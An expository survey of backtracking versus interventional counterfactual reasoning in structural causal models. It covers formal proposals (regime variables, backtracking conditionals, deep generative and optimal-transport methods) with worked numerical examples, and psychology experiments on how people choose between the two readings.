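To get the backtracking answer, we keep every regime variable at "obs" in the alternative history. To get the interventional answer, we set R_A* = 0, keep the other regime variables at "obs" and require the rest of the background to stay the same. We can also leave the matter open and let the backtracking conditional weigh the possibilities. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.2 to the court's withholding its order and 0.05 to A's disobeying, independently, and allows no other changes. Three backgrounds fit the antecedent:

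| Court order U* | Regime R_A* | Probability before rescaling | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | obs | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | lives |
| 0 | 0 (A disobeys) | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | lives |
| 1 | 0 (A disobeys) | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | dies |

The total is 0.24, so the probability that the prisoner dies is 0.04 / 0.24, or one in six. If we swap the two figures, so that A is unreliable and the court rarely changes its mind, the probability rises to 0.19 / 0.24, or about 79%. The four original equations could not represent the historian's beliefs about the rifleman, but the model now includes them as numbers. We could also add a variable for the captain's regime to cover the case where the captain refuses to pass on the order.

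Regime variables also make more antecedents feasible. "Had A not shot although the captain signalled" now has an answer, because that combination can occur when R_A* = 0. Regime variables can also reveal causal direction. If both lights start on, setting R_X to "off" turns light Y off when X powers it and leaves it on otherwise, so the three wirings no longer map backgrounds to outcomes in the same way.

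However, the scheme requires knowing the individual equations again, and specifying how readily each law can be broken compared with how readily each background fact can be changed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues present it as a first attempt and leave a fuller account to future work. The scheme also makes the contrast between a broken law and a different past less fundamental, because a disobedient rifleman breaks a law in the original model but is only an unusual background condition in the extended one.

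### Counting changes

Most earlier accounts of backtracking did not use probabilities and looked for the alternative history with the fewest changes. As von Kügelgen and colleagues summarise his 2005 account, the philosopher Eric Hiddleston counts the background variables whose values have changed. They point out that their own framework can imitate this by measuring the distance between two backgrounds similarly.

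Counting changed variables works well for the firing squad, where one change is enough and only one is available. It works less well for the worker, because changing only U_Y and changing only U_X each count as one change, so pay of 3 and pay of 4 tie for first place. The equal split loses because it changes two variables, even though it changes each by only half as much. Unlike the bell curves, a count can't reflect that two small differences may be more plausible than one large one.

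Tyrus Fisher's 2017 account applies Hiddleston's condition whenever some background produces the antecedent under the existing laws. Otherwise, it allows the smallest number of interventions that will produce the antecedent. So the prisoner would have lived if A had not shot, but would have died if A had not shot even though the captain signalled. The account answers both questions without needing probabilities. But it always changes the background rather than break a law, however far-fetched the new background is. In the regime-variable model, that would mean treating A's disobedience as far less probable than any change in the court's decision, which is a poor assumption about a rifleman known to be squeamish.

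### Doing without the backtracking conditional

Two recent proposals compute backtracking counterfactuals without a special distribution over backgrounds. *Causality Without Causal Models* starts from an ordering of possible situations by closeness to the actual one. If the closest situation in which the antecedent holds has a different background, the counterfactual backtracks. To prevent this, the reasoner adds the actual background to the facts that the imagined situation must share with the real one. She can also allow partial backtracking by fixing only some of the antecedent's causes. For example, if she fixes the captain's signal, supposing that A had acted differently no longer changes what she concludes about the court.

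The switch between readings is simpler than a regime variable for every equation, but it relies on something similar. If the court's order stays fixed and A does not shoot, some law must fail, so the set of possible situations has to include ones in which A disobeys. The closeness ordering also does the same job as the backtracking conditional, although the paper describes its approach as needing no special mechanism for backtracking. Someone still has to supply the ordering, and it only ranks situations, so it cannot give a probability such as "one in six".

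Park and colleagues go further and remove the equations. They assign probabilities directly to pairs of outcomes, one in the actual world and one in the imagined world. Their example is a student who may or may not attend a revision class and then passes or fails an exam. With two yes-or-no facts in each world, the full table has 16 entries. These are the four for a student who actually skipped the class and failed, using the invented numbers in the paper:

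| In the imagined world | Attends, passes | Attends, fails | Skips, passes | Skips, fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to choose | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Forced to attend | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

If we had observed this student attending, the probability of a pass would have been 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 20%. This backtracking answer takes a single division. If someone had forced the student to attend, the probability would have been 0.04 / 0.17, or about 24%. The second row does not follow from the first. Park and colleagues have to add it separately because they treat interventions and counterfactuals as independent ideas, so either can occur without the other. Pearl instead defines counterfactuals in terms of interventions.

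They also show that every backtracking model of the kind described above determines such a table. We fill it in by adding up the joint probabilities of all the pairs (u*, u) that produce each pair of outcomes. The table doesn't include the equations or the background, so the three ways of wiring the lights all give the same table. Starting from the table is harder for anyone building a system, because a table for ten yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries that someone must specify or estimate. A causal model can generate them from ten equations and a distribution over backgrounds. The table also doesn't show whether the same laws hold in both worlds. In the example of the collapsed healthcare system they presumably don't, so a user who wants every law kept has to check this before relying on the numbers.

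## Deciding which background facts may change

If the worker's training had been 3, her expected pay could have been anything from 3 to 4, depending on how readily her skill changes compared with the other influences on her training. More payroll data would not narrow that range, because each record describes one worker in one history. Many records can reveal how skill and training vary across the workforce, but none pairs a worker with the person she would have been in other circumstances. De Aguas and Jullum make the general point that observational data can inform the distribution of actual backgrounds, but do not generally determine how to pair each one with an alternative.

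Experiments don't help decide which background facts may change either, because two analysts who disagree only about the backtracking conditional share the same equations and the same P(U), and so predict the same result for every experiment. Following one worker for several years helps more, because it shows how her circumstances change. But someone must still decide whether changes over time are a good guide to how her circumstances might have differed at a single time.

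The modeller therefore has to supply the conditional, which controls how much information the two worlds share, as Park and colleagues put it.

### Distance, prior or both

Von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss three general rules. The first penalises distance:

P_B(u* | u) = exp(−d(u*, u)) / c(u)

Here d measures how far the alternative background is from the actual one, and c(u) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The actual background is always the most probable alternative. For example, the worker's bell curves use squared differences as the distance. A more general version of this distance can also represent changes that tend to occur together.

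The bell curves are symmetric, but not every such rule is, because c(u) can vary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues state that all such rules are symmetric. Suppose a background variable can only be 0, 1 or 2, and d is the difference between two values. A move from 0 to 1 then has probability 0.24, but a move from 1 to 0 has probability 0.21, because 1 has two close neighbours and 0 has only one.

The second rule ignores the actual background and uses the prior alone, P_B(u* | u) = P(u*). This turns backtracking into ordinary conditioning. For every pair that fits the facts z and the antecedent x*, cross-world abduction gives

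P_B(u*, u | x*, z) = P(u*) P(u) / [P(x*) P(z)]

Marginalisation sums this over every u that produces z. Those P(u) sum to P(z), which cancels and leaves P(u*) / P(x*). This is P(u* | x*), the distribution of u* given only x*, so prediction gives P(y* | x*), which doesn't depend on the observed facts z. The worker's expected pay is therefore 4.5, the same as any other worker's, whatever she actually earned.

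The third rule is a weighted mix:

P_B(u* | u) ∝ P(u*)^α × exp(−β d(u*, u))

A larger α favours backgrounds that are common in the population, and a larger β favours backgrounds close to the actual one. For the worker, let d be half the sum of the squared differences. Each alternative background variable then has a bell curve whose mean is β/(α + β) times its actual value. After conditioning on training of 3, her expected skill is 1.5 under all three rules, but her expected pay is 4.5 − β/(α + β):

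| Rule | α | β | Mean of U_Z* | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Equal mix | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Prior alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

Her actual U_Z is −1, so she earns one unit less than predicted from her skill and training. The rules differ in how much of that shortfall remains in the alternative history.

The psychologists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed an older rule in 2015 for yes-or-no variables. It keeps each background variable's actual value with probability s and otherwise draws a new value from the prior. If we apply it to the worker with s = 0.5, her expected pay is again 4, but there is a 78% chance that exactly one of U_X and U_Y kept its actual value. Under the equal mix, both almost certainly change a little. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider the rule quite restrictive because each variable must either keep its actual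 value or get a new one that doesn't depend on it.

### Backtracking in deep generative models

These rules are easy to apply to three equations, but for images the sums and integrals become intractable. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a search. Each variable in the causal model has its own neural network, which computes the variable from its causes and a set of background numbers. The paper assumes that each network is invertible, so that the variable and its causes determine the background numbers exactly. Abduction then gives a single set of background numbers instead of a distribution.

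One of their examples asks what a handwritten digit would have looked like if its strokes had been brighter. The method has three steps:

1. Run the networks backwards from the actual digit to find its background, u.
2. Search for alternative backgrounds that produce the required brightness, preferring those close to u.
3. Run the networks forwards from each alternative background to produce a new digit.

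The search can use constrained optimisation to find the most probable, and therefore closest, background that produces the antecedent. It can also use Langevin Monte Carlo to sample such backgrounds. This method takes many small steps, each combining a move towards more probable backgrounds with random noise, so it visits backgrounds roughly in proportion to their probability.

In the digit data, thicker strokes tend to be brighter, so the backtracking answer is a brighter, thicker digit. An intervention on brightness would leave thickness, one of its causes, unchanged and could produce a thin, bright digit unlike any in the training data. The optimisation version also does not change background numbers that cannot affect the antecedent, so the image's own background numbers stay the same and the picture changes only because its thickness and brightness do. Kladny and colleagues also apply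 the method to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

The method needs a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. One of the two types of network it uses, the variational autoencoder, is only approximately invertible. Less obviously, the method also assumes a particular distance between backgrounds, which depends on how the model represents them. Suppose we record the worker's U_Y in units half as large, so its value is 2 instead of 1, and adjust the training equation to match. The model fits the data equally well, but the same change in U_Y now counts as twice the distance. The closest background that gives training of 3 then has skill of 1.8 instead of 1.5, and her pay is 3.8 instead of 3.5. Kladny and colleagues give every background number a standard normal prior, which fixes the units for a single number. But an image has many background numbers, and networks can represent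 them in different ways that fit the data equally well but put different images close together.

### Backtracking only as far as realism requires

Hao and colleagues, whose braking bus example appeared earlier, use realism to decide how much to backtrack. Their method, natural counterfactuals, makes the smallest change to the antecedent's causes that keeps every changed value reasonably probable given its own causes. If intervening on the antecedent alone would be realistic, the method doesn't backtrack.

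Suppose "reasonably probable" excludes the top and bottom 5% of values. For the worker to have training of 3 with skill of 1, U_Y would have to be 2, which is excluded because it is in the top 2.3%. U_Y can be at most about 1.64, so her skill must rise to at least 1.36, and the smallest sufficient change gives pay of about 3.36. If we exclude only the top and bottom 1%, U_Y can be 2, so her skill stays at 1 and her pay is 3, as in the interventional answer.

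In tests on simulated data and images, Hao and colleagues report smaller prediction errors than for interventional counterfactuals. This is good evidence that learned models are more reliable in realistic situations, but weaker evidence about which situation the user meant, because the two methods make predictions about different situations. The cut-off is also a choice, and in the worker's case the method no longer backtracks if the cut-off is lowered from 5% to 1%.

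### Keeping part of the background fixed

A distance penalty makes large changes improbable but lets every background variable change a little. De Aguas and Jullum instead ask the modeller to list the variables that may change, called the scope, and all other background variables keep their actual values. A separate rule, called the kernel, specifies how plausible alternative values are for the variables in the scope. The method is full backtracking if the scope contains every background variable, and if the scope is empty, the alternative history is the same as the actual one.

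They use the same three equations and the same observation as the worker example. If each variable in the scope gets a bell curve with variance 1 around its actual value, training of 3 has these consequences:

| Variables that may change | Expected skill | Expected pay | Variance of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_Y | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| U_X | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| U_X and U_Y | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
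| U_Z | no answer | no answer | – |

In the first two rows, the antecedent allows only one value for the variable in the scope, so the shape of the kernel makes no difference. The third row has the same averages as full backtracking but not the extra uncertainty from U_Z, which has no effect on training. In the last row, skill and U_Y keep their actual values, so training stays at 2 and the antecedent is infeasible.

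Their feasibility rule requires an antecedent to be in the support of the alternative history's distribution, given the facts and the scope. For discrete variables, such as yes-or-no ones, this means the facts and the antecedent must have a positive joint probability. They prove that widening the scope never makes a feasible antecedent infeasible, provided the wider kernel still permits everything the narrower one did when the added variables keep their actual values. A modeller whose query has no answer can therefore add variables to the scope until it has one.

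The rule does not rank scopes when neither contains the other. "Had her pay been 3" is feasible whether only U_Y or only U_Z may change. She would have had more training if U_Y changed, and the same training but better luck if U_Z changed.

An endogenous variable can change even when its own background variable is held fixed. De Aguas and Jullum show this with Adult, a standard dataset of census records. They trained a classifier to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 from education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation, and fitted a causal model of how these features arise. For each of 200 people with an unfavourable prediction, they generated 1,000 alternative histories. In one test, only the background variable for education could change, and its new value was drawn from the prior. Among the histories with a favourable prediction, 99.6% had more education, 77% had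 longer hours and 63% had a different occupation (averaged over people). Hours and occupation changed because they depend on education in the causal model. A user who wants occupation to stay the same has to ask for that separately.

### Replacing a different past with a policy

A revision of the past is hard to act on, so de Aguas and Jullum also ask when a policy that sets some later variables, which they call the frontier, could reproduce it. They give two conditions that together are sufficient for this.

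First, setting the frontier to its revised values in the actual background must give every variable the question is about its revised value. In the worker's case, suppose only U_X may change and the question is about pay. Setting her training to 3 would give pay of 3, but her pay in the revised history is 4, because higher skill also raises pay directly. Training is therefore not an adequate frontier. Skill is adequate, because setting it to 2 raises her training to 3 and her pay to 4.

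The second condition is that the revised value must not reveal anything further about how the person would respond to it. One of the paper's examples violates this condition. Recast in medical terms, it involves a drug that nobody has taken. Half the patients were close to getting a prescription, and these are exactly the patients the drug would cure. A small revision of the past gives the drug to those patients, so everyone who takes it in the alternative history recovers. But the patients' records are identical, so a policy cannot distinguish those who would benefit. If it gave the drug to a random half of the patients, it would cure only half of those who took it.

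If both conditions hold, the policy gives the same explanation as the revised past. But the policy may still be useless for planning, because it can depend on facts that nobody knows until after the outcome.

### Moving a whole distribution

Kladny and colleagues avoid uncertainty about the actual background by using invertible networks. In many models, though, several backgrounds could have produced the same facts. In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) start from the full distribution of backgrounds that fit the facts. They then move it onto the backgrounds that produce the antecedent, keeping the average squared distance moved as small as possible. This average is a standard quantity in the mathematical field of optimal transport.

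Their projection theorem shows that if the set of backgrounds that produce the antecedent is closed and not empty, it is optimal to move each possible actual background to the nearest point in that set. Any plan that produces the antecedent must move each background at least its distance from the set, and this plan moves each one exactly that far.

One of their examples has three equations:

- X₁ := U₁
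- X₂ := X₁² + X₁U₂ + U₂²
- X₃ := X₁X₂ + U₃

We observe X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 1. Then U₁ = 0 and U₃ = 1, but U₂ could be 1 or −1, with equal probability. Suppose that X₂ had been 2. If U₂ was 1, the nearest background that makes X₂ = 2 has U₁ = 0.187 and U₂ = 1.312, which gives X₃ = 1.374. If U₂ was −1, the nearest one has U₁ = −0.187 and U₂ = −1.312, which gives X₃ = 0.626. X₃ would therefore have been 1.374 or 0.626, each with probability one half.

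In this answer, U₁ and U₂ are either both positive or both negative, although the original model treats them as independent. Liu and colleagues also offer a version that requires the alternative background variables to be independent. It keeps U₁ at 0 and moves U₂ to √2 or −√2, so X₃ is 1 either way. The average squared distance rises from 0.13 to 0.17. Liu and colleagues point out that dependence is not an error in itself, because conditioning on facts often makes independent causes dependent. The independent version is for users who want to treat the new background as a population in its own right.

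Transport also differs from the three-step procedure in not treating the antecedent as evidence about the actual background. Suppose the facts leave two equally probable backgrounds, one at distance 1 from the nearest background that produces the antecedent and the other at distance 2. Transport moves both and keeps them at 50% each. Under the three-step procedure, the closer one ends up with 95% if the backgrounds that produce the antecedent form a flat surface and the plausibility of a change falls off as exp(−distance²). The transport answer includes every actual history that fits the facts, even those that make the antecedent far-fetched.

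Liu and colleagues prove that some backtracking conditional reproduces each transport solution. However, that conditional can depend on both the facts and the question, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues specify theirs before either is known. The proof also doesn't rely on the solution being optimal, so it would work for any distribution over backgrounds that produce the antecedent. The theorem shows that transport is compatible with the earlier framework but gives no reason to prefer the optimal distribution.

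The method requires a known causal model and can take a lot of computation. If ten equations each allow two background values, the method has 1,024 combinations to change. The basic version can handle each combination separately, but the independent version has to satisfy the antecedent for all of them together. In a test with ten variables, the basic version scored 0.795, where lower is better. The three solvers for the independent version scored between 0.798 and 1.251, and two of them were far from the best solution.

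### How arbitrary the answers are

All these methods leave a choice to the modeller, so one might object that she can get whatever answer she wants. Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice matters for the conditionals that others use, changing only the conditional and keeping the model, facts and antecedent fixed. The table gives the standard deviation of the outcome for the example above and for a second model. The first three conditionals have the same variance but different shapes, and the last three are bell curves of different widths.

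| Conditional | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Laplace (a sharper peak and heavier tails) | 1.55 | 1.09 |
| Bell curve, same variance | 1.70 | 1.10 |
| Bell curve, twice the variance | 2.20 | 1.31 |
| Bell curve, one tenth of the variance | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Bell curve, one fiftieth of the variance | 0.42 | 0.92 |

The curve's shape made little difference here, but its width made a large one. The narrowest curve gave the smallest spread in the first model but not in the second. Liu and colleagues use this sensitivity to motivate their transport method. But transport also needs a distance, so changing the units of one background variable would change its answer too.

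De Aguas and Jullum propose limiting the problem by stating the scope, reporting how the answer varies with the kernel, or giving bounds.

Stating the scope is the most useful of these. Someone can check and dispute the claim "If only the other influences on her training had been different, her pay would have been 3", which doesn't depend on a kernel. Stating the scope also replaces a hidden number with a question that a manager could answer, namely whether we want to imagine her skill being different. It does not show that the scope was the right one.

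A sensitivity report can show that part of an answer is secure. The worker's pay, for example, would have gone up by at least one unit on average, whatever the variances of the bell curves. In the Adult test, the parameter ρ controls how closely the alternative background follows the actual one, from 0 (a fresh draw from the prior) to 1 (no change). These are the average probabilities of a favourable prediction:

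| Background variables that may change | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only | 7.6% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| All four features | 8.2% | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| Every background variable | 8.9% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

The probability depends heavily on ρ, but the order of the scopes doesn't. The table doesn't show that, with ρ = 0.9 and only education free to change, 57.5% of the people had no favourable history among the 1,000 alternatives, so any explanation averaged over the favourable histories leaves them out.

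Bounds are the most cautious option because they allow every possible pairing of actual and alternative backgrounds. Suppose 70% of loan applicants have high debt and are rejected. In the alternative histories, 60% of all applicants are approved, and 55% of all applicants are approved with high debt. Since 70% and 60% add up to 130%, at least 30% of applicants must be rejected with high debt in fact and approved in the alternative. By the same reasoning, at least 25% are rejected with high debt in fact and approved with high debt in the alternative. De Aguas and Jullum prove that, under any pairing, at least 25/30, or 83%, of the applicants in the first overlap still have high debt in the alternative.

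The bounds are usually much wider. If the overall approval rate is the same in the alternative histories as in the real ones, rejections and approvals add up to at most 100%, so the two groups need not overlap and the bounds are 0 and 1. In the Adult test, this happened in 16 of 18 settings. Supplying the size of the overlap reduced the median width to 0.12, but the overlap is a fact about pairs of histories, which the data could not provide. Bounds are therefore a good way to check whether the data support an answer, but they will rarely be narrow enough to give one.

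### Where an interventional answer cuts

Interventional answers also depend on a choice, although it is easier to miss. They assume that the background stays the same and only the antecedent's equation fails. Data about what happened do not support this assumption any better than they support a backtracking conditional. The assumption is conventional, so two analysts with the same model will usually make it without discussion and reach the same answer.

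The convention works when the antecedent names one variable and its value, but it doesn't settle "had the two riflemen not both shot". Cutting any one of three equations can make this true. If we cut A's or B's, the other man still shoots and the prisoner dies. If we cut the captain's, neither man shoots and the prisoner lives. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that Pearl's semantics can be read as minimising the number of variables intervened on, but each of these cuts intervenes on one variable, so they tie. Their extended model with regime variables can break the tie using a judgement about which law is most likely to fail. Backtracking requires the same kind of judgement about the background.

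A cut can also produce an outcome that the model's original equations could not. Liu and colleagues checked three models for this. In the first, the original equations could have produced the interventional outcome in every background that fit the facts. In the second, they could have done so in backgrounds that make up 88% of the probability, and in the third, in none. The intervention in the third model sets a variable to 10, which the variable's own equation cannot produce unless its causes change. Backtracking can reach 10 by changing those causes.

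However, the choice of where to cut is easier to check than the choice of which background facts may change. A person could try each cut, at least in principle, by unloading A's rifle one day and stopping the captain from signalling on another, and seeing whether the prisoner survives. There is no such experiment for the claim that the worker's skill would have changed more readily than her manager's enthusiasm for courses.

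## Which reading people and language models adopt

An AI system has to learn from the person asking which reading she wants, but people rarely say. In 1979, David Lewis retold a story from a 1959 paper by P. B. Downing in which a speaker switches from one reading to the other. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so the speaker first concludes that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. The speaker then reasons that Jim is too proud to ask for help so soon after a quarrel. If he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel yesterday, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help him.

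Each argument sounds reasonable, but they can't both be right about the same imagined situation. The first assumes that the quarrel happened and Jim somehow overcomes his pride, while the second assumes that Jim is still proud and the quarrel never happened. Someone who asks an AI assistant "Would Jack help if Jim asked?" might want either answer.

### Why Lewis preferred the first answer

Lewis's standard way of resolving the vagueness of counterfactuals favours the first answer. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, quotes the priorities that Lewis used to decide which possible worlds are most similar to ours. In order of importance, they are:

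1. Avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region that matches the real world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

In one world, a tiny miracle this morning makes Jim swallow his pride, and everything before that matches our world perfectly. In another, a tiny miracle yesterday prevents the quarrel. The first world ranks higher on the second priority because its perfect match lasts a day longer. It also ranks above a world with no miracle, whose whole past would be different. The list doesn't mention Jim's character, so his acting out of character doesn't count further against the first world, although many people would consider that the stranger of the two changes.

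Lewis also wanted this default for his counterfactual theory of causation, in which, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If backtracking counterfactuals counted, Jim's silence today would be a cause of yesterday's quarrel, since without the silence there would have been no quarrel.

Stern gives a more practical reason. Pete Carroll coached the Seattle Seahawks in a Super Bowl that they lost after he called a pass on their last offensive play. He may wonder what would have happened if he had called a run. If he holds the circumstances fixed and considers only the effects of that call, he learns something he can use the next time he is in a similar position. He could also ask what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run, but the answer would not help him choose plays.

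Lewis also explained how a conversation can come to favour backtracking. If someone offers a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners will adopt a reading on which the speaker could be right, then return to the standard reading afterwards. Arregui (2005), in *layering modalities*, observes that people usually judge backtracking counterfactuals false, but that context and the construction "would have to have" make them easier to accept. For example, "there would have to have been no quarrel" sounds better than "there would have been no quarrel".

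Later philosophers made the role of context more specific. In Justin Khoo's 2017 account, a counterfactual concerns the ways history could still have gone from some past time, and context supplies the time. If that time is this morning, the quarrel has already happened and Jack refuses, but if it is two days ago, the quarrel can still be avoided. James Woodward ties the choice to the purpose of the question. In the 2021 passage that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, he adds that backtracking is important in diagnosis, where we reason from a symptom to what must have gone wrong. He thinks the two kinds of counterfactual have different truth conditions, so neither is a mistaken version of the other. Stern reports that Woodward also doubts that people should judge similarity by Lewis's priorities, or that they would, which is partly an empirical question.

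### The order of the questions

Early experiments seemed to contradict one another. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) describes two of them. In 2005, Sloman and Lagnado told participants that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D had occurred. This is the structure of the firing squad. Asked what would have happened if B had not occurred, 80% said D would still have occurred and 79% said A would have, which are the interventional answers. With more concrete stories, the figures were 78% and 81%.

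Rips and Edwards used abstract devices with the same structure, and almost all their participants backtracked. They said that if component B had not operated, A, C and D would not have operated either. Earlier studies by Rips (2010) and by Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann (2012) had also found backtracking. The answers depended on how common the causes were, on whether an effect needed all its causes or just one, and on whether causes always produced their effects. Pearl's account can't explain any of these results because it never changes anything upstream.

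Rips and Edwards also found that people backtracked less when the question said that B had "failed" than when it said that B had "not operated". A failure suggests a fault inside B. People also backtracked less when A only usually made B operate, since an unreliable link gives another explanation for B being off.

Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that the two studies also differed in the order of their questions. Sloman and Lagnado always asked about the effect, D, before the cause, A. Rips and Edwards let people answer in any order, and most worked from left to right, starting with A. To test whether the order mattered, Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the Rips and Edwards study online with 40 people, who each answered 72 questions about eight devices. The average answers correlated at 0.92 with the originals. For a reliable device in which D needed both B and C, 24 people backtracked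 when they supposed that B was off, and 8 gave the interventional pattern.

They then recruited 320 people and fixed the order. Each person saw one device and answered three questions, and could not revise an answer after moving on. Half answered about A, then C, then D, and the other half answered in reverse. There were four devices, and the two readings disagree about D for only two of them:

| Actual state | What D needs | Supposition | D on the interventional reading | D on the backtracking reading |
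|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | B or C | B off | on | off |
| All on | B and C | B off | off | off |
| All off | B or C | B on | on | on |
| All off | B and C | B on | off | on |

The order of the questions changed the answers about D in the first and last rows but not significantly in the other two. On a scale from −1 (D would not have operated) to 1 (it would have), the average answer for the first device was 0.5 when people considered D first and 0 when they considered A first. For the last device, the averages were −0.58 and 0. In both cases, considering D, the effect, first moved people towards the interventional answer.

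Across all four devices, these are the numbers of people whose three answers fitted one reading throughout:

| Order of questions | Backtracking throughout | Interventional throughout | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D (cause first) | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| D, C, A (effect first) | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Order had a clear effect, but about half the participants in each group fitted neither reading. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people reason about one part of the device at a time instead of working out a complete alternative history. For example, someone might say that D would still have operated, so C must have operated too. She then has trouble with A, which controls both B and C, because B is off and C is on. She can say that A was on and B was faulty, or that A was off and C started by itself. Answers about A were in fact the least certain of the three.

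Order can't be the whole explanation, because people in the first experiment also tended to start with A but backtracked much more than the cause-first group in the second. Gerstenberg and colleagues speculate that seeing many devices, some reliable and some not, encouraged people to make their answers causally consistent.

These results suggest that a user may not have a reading in mind yet, which is a problem for the idea that an AI system should find out which one she means. A clarifying question such as "What would have stopped B?" directs her attention to the causes, so it could lead her to adopt a reading rather than reveal one she already had.

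### Making sense of what someone says

In those experiments, the researchers asked directly about the earlier cause. Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman (2014) studied a less obvious trigger for backtracking in *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals*. They suggest that people backtrack if and only if they need to do so to make a counterfactual true.

John is at a birthday party. Abby says, "If John weren't drinking alcohol, then he wouldn't have brought a gift." Drinking doesn't cause people to bring gifts, so her remark makes sense only if she is imagining that John isn't at the party, which would explain both why he isn't drinking and why he didn't bring a gift. "If John weren't drinking alcohol, then he wouldn't act wildly" makes sense without imagining him absent, because drinking directly causes wild behaviour.

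The researchers gave seven pairs of this kind to people online and analysed answers from 128 of them. The question was whether the speaker was asking the listener to assume a change in the common cause, such as John's being at the party. People said yes more often for remarks like the one about the gift. The average scores were 39 and 30, and the difference was statistically reliable. (The researchers had transformed the proportions before averaging them, so these scores may not be percentages.)

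Han and colleagues tested whether the first result arose simply because people associate parties more strongly with gifts than with wild behaviour. They asked a second group how probable the common cause would be if the consequence were absent, such as how likely Candice is to be pregnant if she isn't buying baby furniture, or if she isn't gaining weight. Across the 109 people whose answers they analysed, the average was 44% for consequences like the furniture and 49% for consequences like the weight gain. The difference is small, and they conclude that weak association doesn't explain the first result.

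A third test used an abstract device and 73 students. All three components were off, and the students had to accept the statement "If B were operating, then C would be operating". They then said whether A would be operating:

| How the device works | A would be on | A would be off |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B and C | 68% | 32% |
| A causes B and C, and B also causes C | 36% | 64% |

In the first device, B has no effect on C, so only A can connect them. In the second, B is enough to turn C on. The difference between the groups supports the proposed trigger, but "if and only if" is too strong, because about a third of the students backtracked when they didn't need to, and about a third failed to backtrack when they needed to.

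The finding fits Lewis's remark about cooperative listeners. It also matters for conversation, because users often assert counterfactuals rather than ask about them. A user might say, "If the server hadn't crashed, the backup wouldn't have failed either", to a system that knows the crash could not have affected the backup. The system could reply that she is wrong, or it could infer that she is imagining a night without the power cut that stopped both the server and the backup.

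### Lucas and Kemp's model

An account of all this behaviour has to allow both the interventional and the backtracking reading. Lucas and Kemp present a single model that does so in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (2015). As described earlier, each background variable keeps its actual value with probability s (the "stability") and is otherwise redrawn from the prior. The reasoner can treat the antecedent either as an intervention or as an observation in the imagined world, and an observation is evidence about the variable's causes. Pearl's account is the special case in which s = 1 and the antecedent is treated as an intervention.

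In their example, someone cooks bacon on 90% of mornings. The bacon sets off the smoke alarm if the air currents are right, which they are 90% of the time, and nothing else sets it off. This morning there was bacon and the alarm sounded. If the alarm had not sounded, would there still have been bacon?

Take s = 0.9. The probability that there is bacon in the imagined world, before we suppose anything about the alarm, is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The probability that the air currents are right is also 0.99. If we suppose that someone disabled the alarm, its silence is no evidence about breakfast, and the probability of bacon stays at 0.99. If we suppose that we observed a silent alarm, two kinds of history remain:

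- There was bacon but the air currents were wrong: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099
- There was no bacon: 0.01

The probability of bacon is therefore 0.0099 / 0.0199, or about 50%.

Now suppose the household cooks bacon on only 10% of mornings, but did so today. The same calculation gives these results:

| Probability that there would still have been bacon | Bacon on 90% of mornings | Bacon on 10% of mornings |
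|---|---|---|
| Someone disabled the alarm | 99% | 91% |
| We observed a silent alarm | 50% | 9% |

If a cause is rare, a new draw will probably remove it, so the model can produce the kind of sensitivity to base rates that Rips and Dehghani and colleagues found in people.

Unlike most earlier accounts, the model allows changes larger than the smallest one that makes the antecedent true. Lucas and Kemp repeat an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett about a person with four siblings. Under a rule of minimal change, if he had more siblings, he would have exactly five, but most of us would say he might have six.

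Lucas and Kemp compared their model with Pearl's and Rips's, using six new experiments and data from four of Rips's experiments. They report that their model accounts better for people's judgments, both on average and for individuals. But it leaves open whether a person will treat a particular antecedent as an intervention or an observation. It also doesn't take earlier answers into account, so it can't explain why the order of the questions matters.

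### Adding memory to the model

Navarre, Quillien and colleagues propose in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026) that people may treat each answer they have given as a further fact about the imagined world. Suppose a participant in the firing squad case first decides that the prisoner would still have died if rifleman B had not shot. When she then considers the officer, that death is evidence that he gave the order, so the best explanation of why B did not shoot is that B ignored it. If she considers the officer first, she may decide that he gave no order, and then the prisoner probably lives.

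They fitted four models to the answers of the 320 people in the order experiment. Each time, they left out one of the eight groups, fitted the model to the other seven, and measured how well it predicted the group they had left out. The table converts their scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to a person's actual answer:

| Model | Uses earlier answers | Typical probability of the actual answer |
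|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | yes | 58% |
| Interventional | yes | 55% |
| Backtracking | no | 53% |
| Interventional | no | 53% |
| Guessing | – | 50% |

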